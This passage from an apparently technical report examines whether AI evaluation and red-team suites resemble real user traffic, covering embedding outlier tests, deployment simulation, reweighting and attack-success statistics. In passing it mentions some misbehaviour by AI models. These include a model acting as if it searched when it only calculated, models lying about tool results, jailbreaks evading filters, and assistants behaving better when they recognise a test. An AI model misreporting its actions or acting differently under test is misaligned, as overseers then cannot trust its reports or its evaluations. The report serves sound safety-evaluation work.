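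One comparison is closer to the proposed check. It used averaged final-layer embeddings and the distance to ten neighbours, and it included ToxicChat, a collection of real users' chatbot prompts. The AUROC was 0.891 for spam but 0.302 for toxic prompts, so a toxic prompt looked more ordinary than a harmless one about 70% of the time. Only 62 prompts of each kind remained after matching for length, so the exact figure for toxic prompts is uncertain. On Banking77, the collection of bank customers' queries, a similar test treated 27 of the 77 intents as outliers and reached an AUROC of only 0.573.

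This matters for evaluation suites because many are tightly clustered. If a team writes 500 prompts in one style, or fills in 20 templates, the texts will probably resemble one another more than real messages resemble one another. If those texts fall near the middle of widely spread traffic, the item-level check could flag a smaller share of them than of a random sample of traffic, and too many p-values would be near 1.

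Saghir did not test LOF. Within a single cloud of fairly evenly spaced points, LOF is close to the kNN distance divided by a constant, so its ranking should reverse in the same cases. Where the spacing varies, dividing by the local spacing can help. With BERT embeddings of text messages, Xiao and Fan found that kNN ranked spam backwards, scoring 0.334, while LOF scored 0.561. With GloVe, an older embedding, LOF also fell below chance, at 0.447.

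### What an embedding leaves out and what it exaggerates

Two prompts can be close together in an embedding and very different as tests of an assistant. Some of the relevant differences are in the text but faint, and others aren't in the text at all:

- **Difficulty.** "What is 5% interest on £1,000 for a year?" and the same question with daily compounding and two withdrawals are about the same topic, but an assistant is much likelier to get the second one wrong.
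- **Intent.** A developer and a fraudster may both ask how to tell whether a card number is valid. If they use the same words, the embeddings are identical.
- **Conversation history.** "Yes, go ahead" has one embedding, whatever the assistant has just offered to do.
- **Tools.** "Cancel that payment" is a different test for an assistant that can move money than for one that can only explain how.

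The benchmarks contain milder versions of the same problem. Cao and colleagues found that AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6 for hate speech and offensive language, which lay scattered among ordinary messages. They attribute this to sarcasm, cultural references and missing context. Film reviews are also hard, because good and bad reviews of the same film share most of their subject matter. Xiao and Fan instead showed Mistral-7B 100 normal texts and asked it to rate new ones for strangeness. On one set of film reviews it reached 0.731, compared with 0.547 for kNN distance on embeddings from the same family of model. Across all 12 datasets, however, it averaged 0.559, compared with 0.792 for kNN distance. Mistral-7B is small by current standards, and a stronger model may well do better.

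The company can embed more than the last message, such as the whole conversation and a list of the available tools, but the text may then be too long for the embedding model. BERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an instruction at the end of a long conversation would not affect the embedding. And if most of the text is a standard list of tools, two quite different requests may have almost the same embedding.

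Embeddings can also exaggerate differences that have little to do with the assistant's behaviour, such as length, formatting or language. In Saghir's tests, one score based on a model's internal representations appeared to detect spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the spam messages were on average more than twice as long as the ordinary ones. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing, so most of the score's apparent success came from length. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 under the same comparison.

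A company can borrow this method by ranking each test prompt only against calibration prompts of similar length. The p-values remain valid within each length band, but each band has fewer calibration prompts, which raises the smallest possible p-value. The company should also run the ordinary check, because matching by length would hide a real mismatch if users send long, rambling messages and the suite contains only short ones.

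A language model produces one embedding per token, and the results also depend on how the user turns these into a single embedding for the text. Xiao and Fan found that, for one version of Llama 2, using the last token's embedding gave an average AUROC of 0.914 on text-message spam, while averaging the token embeddings gave 0.789. On abstracts of scientific papers, the scores were 0.672 and 0.500 respectively. No embedding method was best on every dataset.

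### Fewer dimensions or more embeddings

Reducing the number of dimensions in an embedding can make LOF worse at detecting outliers. Li and colleagues cut OpenAI's embedding from 3,072 dimensions to 768 using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. LOF's AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.798 when the outliers were world news, and from 0.652 to 0.624 when they were film reviews. LUNAR, a neural network that also uses distances to neighbours, was less affected. Its AUROC fell by 0.017 on the news and rose by 0.017 on the reviews.

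PCA can hurt because it keeps the directions along which ordinary texts vary most, and a strange text may stand out in the directions it discards. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) presents another compression method, but leaves to future work the detection of texts that resemble normal ones and contain misleading information.

Any single embedding may also miss the mismatch between the evaluation suite and deployment, so another approach is to use several. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to reconstruct normal texts from each embedding, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that a text is unusual. They also use disagreement between the embeddings, because normal texts tend to show a consistent pattern across them, which an unusual text may break. Another network sets the weight of each embedding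 for each text. Liu and colleagues warn that equal weights can dilute the informative embeddings with the uninformative ones.

For the item-level check, a simpler version would compute a p-value from each embedding and keep the smallest. With three embeddings, the company would have to multiply that p-value by three to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Compared with using one embedding, this loses some power when one would have been enough, but gains a lot when the company would have picked the wrong one. It doesn't help if the difference between the suite and deployment is not in the text, because none of the three embeddings would reflect it.

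### Measuring power with planted mismatches

The company can test whether the check works on its own data by planting prompts it knows are strange. It can do this easily with its existing logs. For example, it can remove every fraud report from the reference and calibration samples, add 100 of them to a set of held-out ordinary prompts, and count how many of those 100 the check flags. If it flags 40, its power to detect an unfamiliar topic of this kind is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. The company can repeat this with other topics and with subtler changes, such as a manipulative sentence added to an ordinary question.

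A check of the test should also include harmless changes to ordinary requests. If adding a polite opening paragraph or switching from prose to bullet points makes a request fail the test, the embedding gives too much weight to length or format.

Planted prompts can also show that a score is backward, but correcting it is not simple. Saghir used a small labelled set to decide, for each of four tasks, whether high or low scores should count as strange, but the average AUROC on fresh examples rose only from 0.575 to 0.625. Treating both unusually large and unusually small distances as suspicious removed the reversal for toxic comments but lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

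If the company uses planted prompts to choose among embeddings, it needs a second set to measure the power of the one it picks, because the embedding that scores best on the first set does so partly by luck. The company may not need to try every combination of embedding and detector. Xiao and Fan found that results across combinations follow a few common patterns, so a handful of measurements can predict many of the rest.

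The company should report the resulting figure with any pass. A result of "no prompts flagged" is stronger evidence that the suite represents deployment if the check catches 80% of planted fraud reports than if it catches 8%.

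## Obtaining a sample of deployment traffic, and what else it can be used for

Every check described so far needs a sample of deployment traffic. Developers usually want to run these checks before release, when the new system has no traffic, so the sample has to come from somewhere else.

### Where a sample can come from

Before its first release, a company has no logs. The bank could use transcripts of customers' chats with its human staff, which at least concern the right products, although people may express themselves differently when writing to a machine. It could also ask employees or a language model to invent messages, but these would only be a guess at what customers will send.

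A limited trial produces real messages, but only from the people who took part. Volunteers are probably keener on new technology than most customers. Inviting customers at random reduces this bias, though a trial in May would still contain few questions about end-of-year tax statements. The sample is also small. Because the p-values require one message per user, a trial with 1,000 customers supplies only 1,000 usable prompts.

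A company that already has a product can use the logs of its earlier model. Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but privacy rules and technical limits left large gaps. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, traffic from other companies' software and every conversation with a file attached. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the logs could under-represent the topics that safety evaluations cover. Because conversations with attachments are missing, a test prompt such as "Summarise the attached contract" could also look unusual compared with these logs, even though real users send such requests every day.

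Williams and colleagues also removed identifying details automatically before using the conversations. A company that does this should remove such details from its test suite in the same way before embedding it. Otherwise the test prompts could look unusual because they still contain invented names and account numbers.

Outsiders have access only to public collections of conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by people in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe how much it differs from current use. In their sample, about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, came from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, so it probably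 contains more testing of models than everyday use.

WildChat is a better substitute for private traffic than its age suggests. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of its conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in private traffic. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the related study by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger than usual for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about a tool's results. This is probably because WildChat contains hardly any such work.

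### How much prompts differ across time, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to measure how much traffic varies. Their framework, LENS, takes the first prompt of each English conversation and divides the prompts in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal batches that they call months
- by user group, according to how early a person first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent
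- by place, using nine cities and regions such as Tokyo, Paris and California.

They then paired one slice, standing for the data a developer trained on, with another, standing for later deployment. This gave 192 pairs.

To compare two slices, they used a similarity score called MAUVE. It groups the embeddings of both sets of prompts into clusters and calculates the share of each set that falls in each cluster. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each set's shares are from various blends of the two. Comparing with blends avoids infinite values when a cluster contains prompts from only one set. A score near 1 means the shares are almost the same, and a score near 0 means the sets hardly overlap. Unlike LOF, MAUVE therefore responds to wrong proportions.

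Seegmiller and Preum also trained models to see whether the differences mattered. They fine-tuned three base models on 27 sets of prompts and answers, making 81 models. Each model then answered 100 prompts from the other slice in its pair, as did an "oracle" model trained on prompts from that slice. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Difference between the slices | Pairs | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
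|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random splits) | 72 | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Across the 192 pairs, the models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. Both the difference between prompts and the losses grew with the length of the time gap. Later prompts tended to be longer and include explicit instructions about format. For example, an early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one gave the model detailed rules for writing prompts for an image generator.

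The user groups have a higher similarity score than the months, but models lost to the oracle about twice as often in the comparisons by user group. Part of the reason is that the two models in a monthly comparison shared training data. A model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on, say, months 0 to 7, so half of the oracle's months were the same. In the comparisons by user group and place, the two models' training data came from entirely different slices. Heavy users also sent many prompts built on the same template, so the oracle may have been trained on near-copies of the test questions. Even so, a company could not have predicted the losses from the similarity scores alone.

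A model could lose 88% of its comparisons and still give an acceptable answer every time, so these losses are also not failure rates. The base models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger models trained on far more varied data may depend less on which prompts they saw last. Some of the difference between places may also be a difference in language, because Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts but one of their examples from Paris is in French. The MAUVE column is the main result that applies to a test of representativeness. It shows that a sample from the wrong city or the wrong half-year can be very unlike the traffic it is meant to represent.

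### When a new model changes what people ask

A new model can change the traffic, because people try things that the old one could not do. OpenAI also lists product changes, new tools, world events and the time of year as reasons past conversations may not match future ones.

Williams and colleagues measured this effect for one release. They compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour when run on conversations from its own deployment and on conversations from the time of GPT-5.2, about two months earlier. If the rest of the simulation had been perfect, using the older conversations would have made the worst estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That error is modest compared with the differences in LENS, but the two models were similar products from the same company. Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not show what would happen after a sudden jump in capability.

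Traffic also changes while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' system prompts during these periods, so not all of the variation comes from users. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

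A company with only a little recent traffic should put it in the calibration sample. An ordinary prompt gets a valid p-value if it is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, whatever the reference sample contains. Suppose 10% of the bank's customers now ask about a new card that the older logs never mention. If the calibration sample is recent, about 10% of it also concerns the card and also scores high, so the suite's questions about the card do not stand out. This lowers the test's power, because a message in Morse code now has to score higher than the calibration sample's card questions too.

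### How a mismatched sample misleads a test

Tests for benchmark contamination show that a poorly matched comparison sample can produce wrong results. These tests look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models, mostly in cases where they already knew whether the model had seen the questions. Only 201 of 335 results were correct.

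One of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, compares texts suspected of being in the model's training data with a second set that the model has certainly not seen. It computes several scores for each text from the probability the model assigns to it, then tests whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the unseen ones do. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect texts. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis only if the two sets come from the same distribution, so the unseen set serves the same purpose as the calibration sample in the item-level check.

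Zarzecki and colleagues applied the test to three sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. For each benchmark, the suspect texts were the training questions and the unseen texts were the test questions. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. The test was positive for all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, so six of its nine positive results were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and that the test may have detected this difference instead of training. Since the test gave the same result whether or not the model had seen the questions, the three correct results are not very convincing either.

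A second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, trains a language model to write unseen texts instead of requiring real ones. When the language model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could tell them from real text with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The method missed all 16 cases where the text had been used for training and raised four false alarms, so 12 of its 32 results were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues then kept the same statistical test but used imitations from a generator trained on nearly all of the available text, which the classifier could barely distinguish from real text. With these better imitations, the method found 7 of the 16 cases and raised no false alarms, so 23 of its 32 results were correct.

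A company that writes imitation traffic before its first release would face the same problem. Its outlier check might flag good test prompts simply because real people wrote them.

### Evaluating on the traffic itself

The better the sample of traffic, the less a company needs a test of its suite. The company could estimate the new assistant's failure rate directly by running it on the 10,000 or so prompts that the item-level check needs for calibration and grading the answers. If the true rate is 3.1%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.8% to 3.4%.

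OpenAI has done this on a large scale. In December 2025, three of its researchers described "production evaluations" on the company's alignment blog, and in June 2026 Williams and colleagues published a fuller version called deployment simulation. The method has four steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
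3. Use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and to look for new ones.
4. After release, take the same measurements on real traffic and compare.

The similar name "Production Benchmarks" refers to something else, the difficult prompts that OpenAI takes from conversations its earlier models handled badly.

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average (p = 0.66) than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. It did better on large changes, and was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

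The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product, not from the age of the conversations. So even a perfect sample of prompts can give a wrong failure rate if the assistant's tools and settings in the test differ from those in real use.

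Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate these systems' responses. They then asked a second model to pick the real continuation of a coding session, and at first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance. OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying coding sessions from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' requests differ from its customers', so these sessions may not represent deployment.

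### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

A random sample spends most of the grading effort on cases where nothing goes wrong. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, takes a chosen number of prompts from each, and combines the results using the groups' real shares:

estimated failure rate = Σ w_g × (failure rate in the sample from group g)

where w_g is group g's share of the traffic. Take the earlier traffic of 70% coding, 20% writing and 10% medical prompts, with failure rates of 1%, 2% and 20%. The most efficient plan samples each group in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. Medical prompts then make up 29% of the sample instead of 10%. About 1,260 graded answers give the same precision as 2,000 from a random sample. The company has to guess the failure rates in advance to plan this, perhaps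 from its previous model, but a bad guess costs only precision and does not bias the estimate.

For rarer failures, the company can use a model's predictions to decide what to grade. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) draws on statistical methods from the 1940s and 1950s that give some items a higher chance of selection and divide each item's result by its chance of selection. OpenAI's LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation.

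Suppose 1,000 of a million messages lead to a serious failure, and a classifier marks 20,000 messages as risky, including 900 of those 1,000. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about two failures. If the company instead grades 1,000 risky messages and 1,000 others, it should find about 45. To estimate the total, it counts each failure among the risky messages as 20 failures and each one among the others as 980. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 710 to about 340. A random sample would need more than four times as many graded messages to match that. Most of the remaining error comes from the 100 failures that the classifier missed. The sample will usually contain none of them, but if it contains one, that failure adds 980 to the estimate.

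In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) search for inputs that cause a failure too rare for random sampling to find. They use small models and an input distribution they specified exactly, so they can calculate each input's probability and correct their estimate of the failure rate for the search. A company cannot make this correction for prompts its red team invents, because nobody knows the probability that a customer will type a particular sentence.

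### Reweighting the suite

If a company wants to keep its suite, it can use the traffic to correct the suite's average instead of testing whether the average needs correcting. Importance weighting counts each test prompt according to how much more common it is in deployment than in the suite. With w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

E_P[h] = E_Q[w(x) × h(x)],

which the company estimates from n test prompts as

Σ w(x_i) h(x_i) / Σ w(x_i).

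A two-sample classifier can supply the weights, so the company never has to grade an answer to a real user's message.

Unequal weights waste data, because a few prompts can dominate the result. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)²

This equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one prompt has nearly all the weight. For four suites of 500 prompts, with the weights known exactly, the results are:

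| Suite (coding / writing / medical) | Weights | Effective sample size | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 500 | 3.1% | 0.73 points |
| Equal thirds | 2.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 309 | 3.1% | 0.66 points |
| 92 / 5 / 3 | 0.76, 4, 3.3 | 300 | 3.1% | 1.22 points |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.7 for every prompt | 500 | 1.0% | 0.44 points |

The equal split has a smaller effective sample size than the representative suite but gives a more precise estimate, because it has more medical prompts and most failures are medical. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it does not reflect where the failures are. The 92/5/3 suite has almost the same effective sample size as the equal split but nearly twice the standard error, because it contains only 15 medical prompts.

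The last row is dangerous because its estimate is misleadingly precise. Reweighting leaves the coding suite's failure rate at 1%, but because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 500 and the standard error is the smallest in the table. The one remaining warning sign is the average weight before scaling, which should be about 1 but is 0.7 because 30% of the traffic has no counterpart in the suite. Without an assumption about that 30%, the company can conclude only that the deployment failure rate is between 0.7% and 30.7%.

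Importance weighting also assumes that the assistant fails equally often on the same kind of prompt in the suite and in deployment. That assumption is false if the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test, or if the suite's medical questions are easier than real ones in a way the classifier does not detect.

### When the outlier test still earns its place

An outlier test is useful for a suite the company has inherited and does not want to replace. Suppose the bank has run the same 2,000 prompts on every model for three years. Switching to fresh traffic would break the comparison with past results. Scoring the old prompts against recent logs takes little computing and no grading, and could flag questions about accounts the bank no longer offers. A person can then read the flagged prompts and decide which to retire.

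The test can also help when grading is expensive, provided the suite is cheaper to grade than real traffic. If a doctor has to read every answer, 500 prompts cost the same to grade whether they come from traffic or the suite. The suite is cheaper only if doctors have already written model answers or marking guides for it, which let software grade each new assistant. The company then has a good reason to keep the suite and reweight it. The reversed check, which scores traffic against the suite, can find the real prompts that reweighting cannot account for, and the doctors can write new questions like them.

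The third case is an outside evaluator who cannot read the logs. Sheahan and Carroll note that developers usually cannot share private conversations with researchers or safety organisations. A developer could run the outlier check on its own computers and give the evaluator only the p-values for the evaluator's prompts, so no user's message would leave the company. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer's choice of logs and hand over the prompts, which the developer could then use for training.

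Without the developer's help, the evaluator can still compare the suite with WildChat. The test would then flag prompts that look unusual compared with what volunteers typed in 2023 and 2024, which is a reason to reread those prompts but a weak reason to remove them.

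## How benchmarks and red-team suites compare with real traffic

Several researchers have compared published benchmarks with public chat logs or other records of how people use AI. None used LOF, but a test of representativeness would have to detect the kinds of mismatch they found.

### Questions about the climate

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares the ClimaQA benchmark with questions that people had asked chatbots. Language models generated ClimaQA's 3,083 questions from graduate-level textbooks. The users' questions came from WildChat (1,706), LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,331) and ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot for the French public (3,033).

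A language model labelled each question by topic, intent (what the person wanted to achieve) and the form of answer the person would expect. A question could have up to three labels of each type, and the most relevant label counted most.

| | More common in the benchmark | More common among users | Largest gap in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science | Climate policy, energy transition | About 63 points |
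| Intent | Looking up a fact | General advice, help with writing | About 40 points |
| Form of answer | Single values, brief statements, multiple choice | Paragraphs, itemised lists | About 37 points |

The two sets differ by 63 percentage points on one topic, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.63, about twice the distance between the coding suite and its traffic in the earlier example. If the two sets were mixed in equal numbers, someone who knew only a question's topic could tell whether it came from the benchmark or real traffic about 81% of the time.

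The item-level check might still flag few of the benchmark's questions, since users also ask about atmospheric science. If it flagged one, the reason might be the question's textbook wording rather than the benchmark's lack of policy questions. The reversed check would be more likely to find that gap.

Correcting the mix of topics would not be enough, because the differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science. They suggest drawing future benchmark questions from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose mix of topics is close to that of users' questions (a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86, where 1 is identical). That would match only the topics, and someone would still have to turn the reports' paragraphs into requests for advice or help with writing.

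The three sources of real questions had very similar mixes of topics (0.94 to 0.98), so the gap probably isn't specific to one chatbot. But the study covers only one subject and one family of benchmark questions, and its users may not be typical of the public.

### Jobs, or what people use AI for

The result of a comparison can also depend on which data represents deployment. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to categories in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Human annotators agreed with its choices about 90% of the time.

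Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had very few tasks, even though people in them do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think benchmark developers favour tasks that are easy to specify and have results a computer can check. They also warn that a task can be relevant to a job without being realistic, since many benchmark tasks leave out the context and extra steps of real work. About 27% of the tasks needed only one skill.

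Employment figures describe the work people do, which may be quite different from the work they give to AI. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used data on more than four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had matched to job tasks. They sorted the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, into six categories by hand, with some tasks in several categories. Weighted by use, 65.1% of these tasks involved technical assistance, 58.9% reviewing someone's work and 25.5% generating text or ideas.

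These figures make the benchmarks' emphasis on computing look much more reasonable. But Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, which is a large gap. The item-level check would have missed it because it does not test for missing tasks.

Usage data are also biased. People probably stop asking AI for things it does badly, so those tasks are rare in the logs. A developer who matched a suite to current traffic would under-represent the tasks on which a better model could make the most difference. Matching current traffic is correct for estimating this year's failure rate but may not be for deciding what to improve.

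### Harmful requests and ordinary conversation

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compared two suites of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), with ordinary conversation. The ordinary prompts were 9,089 opening messages chosen at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, after removing duplicates.

Kaur turned the prompts into points in two ways. One counts words and short phrases, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and compresses the result to 100 dimensions. The other uses a small embedding model with 384 dimensions. The average similarities were nearly the same with both:

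| Pair of prompts | Word counts | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| One from a benchmark, one from real conversations | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary messages. This is good evidence that the distributions differ, but it doesn't show that individual prompts are unusual. A suite of 500 ordinary coding prompts would produce the same pattern, because coding prompts resemble one another more than they resemble a random mix of coding, writing and medical prompts. Any narrow suite will have a low average similarity to traffic as a whole. The item-level check compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours, so it could give a different result.

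Kaur also measured distances between the whole distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy and a second method that compares them along 500 random directions. The distances from the benchmarks to real conversations ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, and the distances between AdvBench and HarmBench ranged from 0.014 to 0.022. By these measures, the two suites are about as far from each other as from ordinary conversation, even though both consist of harmful requests. If a model scores similarly on both suites, that is therefore not evidence that either represents deployment.

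Kaur limits the conclusion to ordinary traffic because the measurements do not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

### Running the outlier test on a red-team suite

Red-teaming began as a way to learn what kinds of attack work and where a system is weak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that its output was traditionally qualitative but that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. For the original purpose, a prompt that nobody has sent before may be the most valuable one in the suite.

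Developers also write unusual prompts to reach rare situations. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated such prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. OpenAI introduced difficult prompts in its GPT-5.5 system card after earlier models had scored so well on its standard tests that further progress was hard to measure.

If a company ran the item-level check on such a suite, with ordinary traffic as the reference, it should expect many flags. They would confirm that the red team had written unusual prompts, as the company had asked it to. Removing the flagged prompts could do real damage. Suppose a suite has 400 plainly worded harmful requests and 100 that disguise what they are asking for. The assistant fails on 1 of the plain requests and 30 of the disguised ones. The check flags 10 plain requests and 80 disguised ones, and the flagged disguised requests fail as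 often as the rest:

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 500 | 31 | 6.2% |
| After removing flagged prompts | 410 | 7 | 1.7% |

The company has discarded 24 of its 31 known failures, so the assistant now looks more than three times as safe even though it hasn't changed.

The suite might also pass if its prompts are very similar, because they could then look more ordinary than real messages, as the toxic prompts did in Saghir's experiment. Neither result would be a good reason to keep or discard the suite.

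A developer can still use the flags to find mistakes, such as a prompt that a faulty script cut off halfway. Other red-team prompts would be a better reference for this than customer traffic, because the test would then not flag a prompt merely for being an attack.

### The missing sample of real attacks

Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could serve as the reference sample, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

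People who are likely to attack a model may not do so in most of their conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined ordinary chat logs with three sources that seemed more likely to contain attacks. Two came from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker convention, and the third was ShareGPT, a site that encouraged users to post their "wildest" conversations. In most of the conversations the researchers sampled and read from these three sources, people were asking general-knowledge questions or testing what the system could do, perhaps in preparation for a later attempt to get around its restrictions.

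The study therefore sorted conversations automatically, counting one as a successful attack if both sides' messages scored above a toxicity threshold and as a failed attack if only the user's did. This rule would miss a politely worded attack and might flag an angry customer. The conversations labeled as attacks overlapped substantially with the normal ones on several measures of complexity. Complexity is different from distance in an embedding, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that real attacks always stand out.

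A company could use the attacks its own filters have blocked as a sample of real attacks, but this would include only attacks the filters recognise. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and the filters catch 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Crude attacks then make up 82% of the sample. A suite with the correct half-and-half mix would look unrepresentative, and the sample would contain too few of the subtle attacks, which matter most.

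The sample is also likely to be small. One attacker may send hundreds of variations on the same message, so the company should keep only one message per attacker. With 200 attackers, it would have 100 messages for the reference sample and 100 for calibration. In a suite of 500 prompts, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then flag either no prompts or at least 100.

Attackers also adapt when the company fixes a weakness. They have less reason to try it and more reason to look for another, so the fix makes the reference sample out of date. Red-teamers often try to find new attacks before anyone else does. A prompt unlike all past attacks might be unrealistic, or it might be next month's most common attack, and its LOF score doesn't show which. Someone who understands the system has to judge whether an attacker could plausibly find the prompt and would have a reason to use it.

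### Showing that a failure is possible

If a red team finds a prompt that reliably makes the assistant fail, the company knows the assistant can fail that way, however rare such prompts are in real traffic.

A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the red team is. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. With a fixed list of prompts, the company would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same reduction, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptably safe one on 0.05%.

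If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, finding nothing would not change the odds that the model is safe. The company therefore needs to know both success rates, and to estimate the rate against unsafe models, it must run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because a skilled red-teamer bases each prompt on the response to the last.

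### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of a probability that is meaningful only once someone has specified what counts as success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and access to the system. The rate also depends on how researchers combine repeated attempts. If each attempt at a request has an independent 2% chance of success, the rate is 2% for one attempt but 64% for at least one success in 50 attempts, so one team's single-attempt rate isn't comparable with another's 50-attempt rate.

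For this claim, the suite has to represent the attacks in the stated threat model, whether or not they resemble ordinary traffic. The suite's size then sets how much a clean result can establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 520, the size of AdvBench, this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%,

which is the 95% upper limit given earlier, for that distribution of prompts only. Kaur also calculates how often a suite of this size would miss a problem:

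| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Safety benchmarks can still support claims about common failures, and a developer can work out in advance which claims those are, so Kaur objects to the view that this limit makes them close to worthless.

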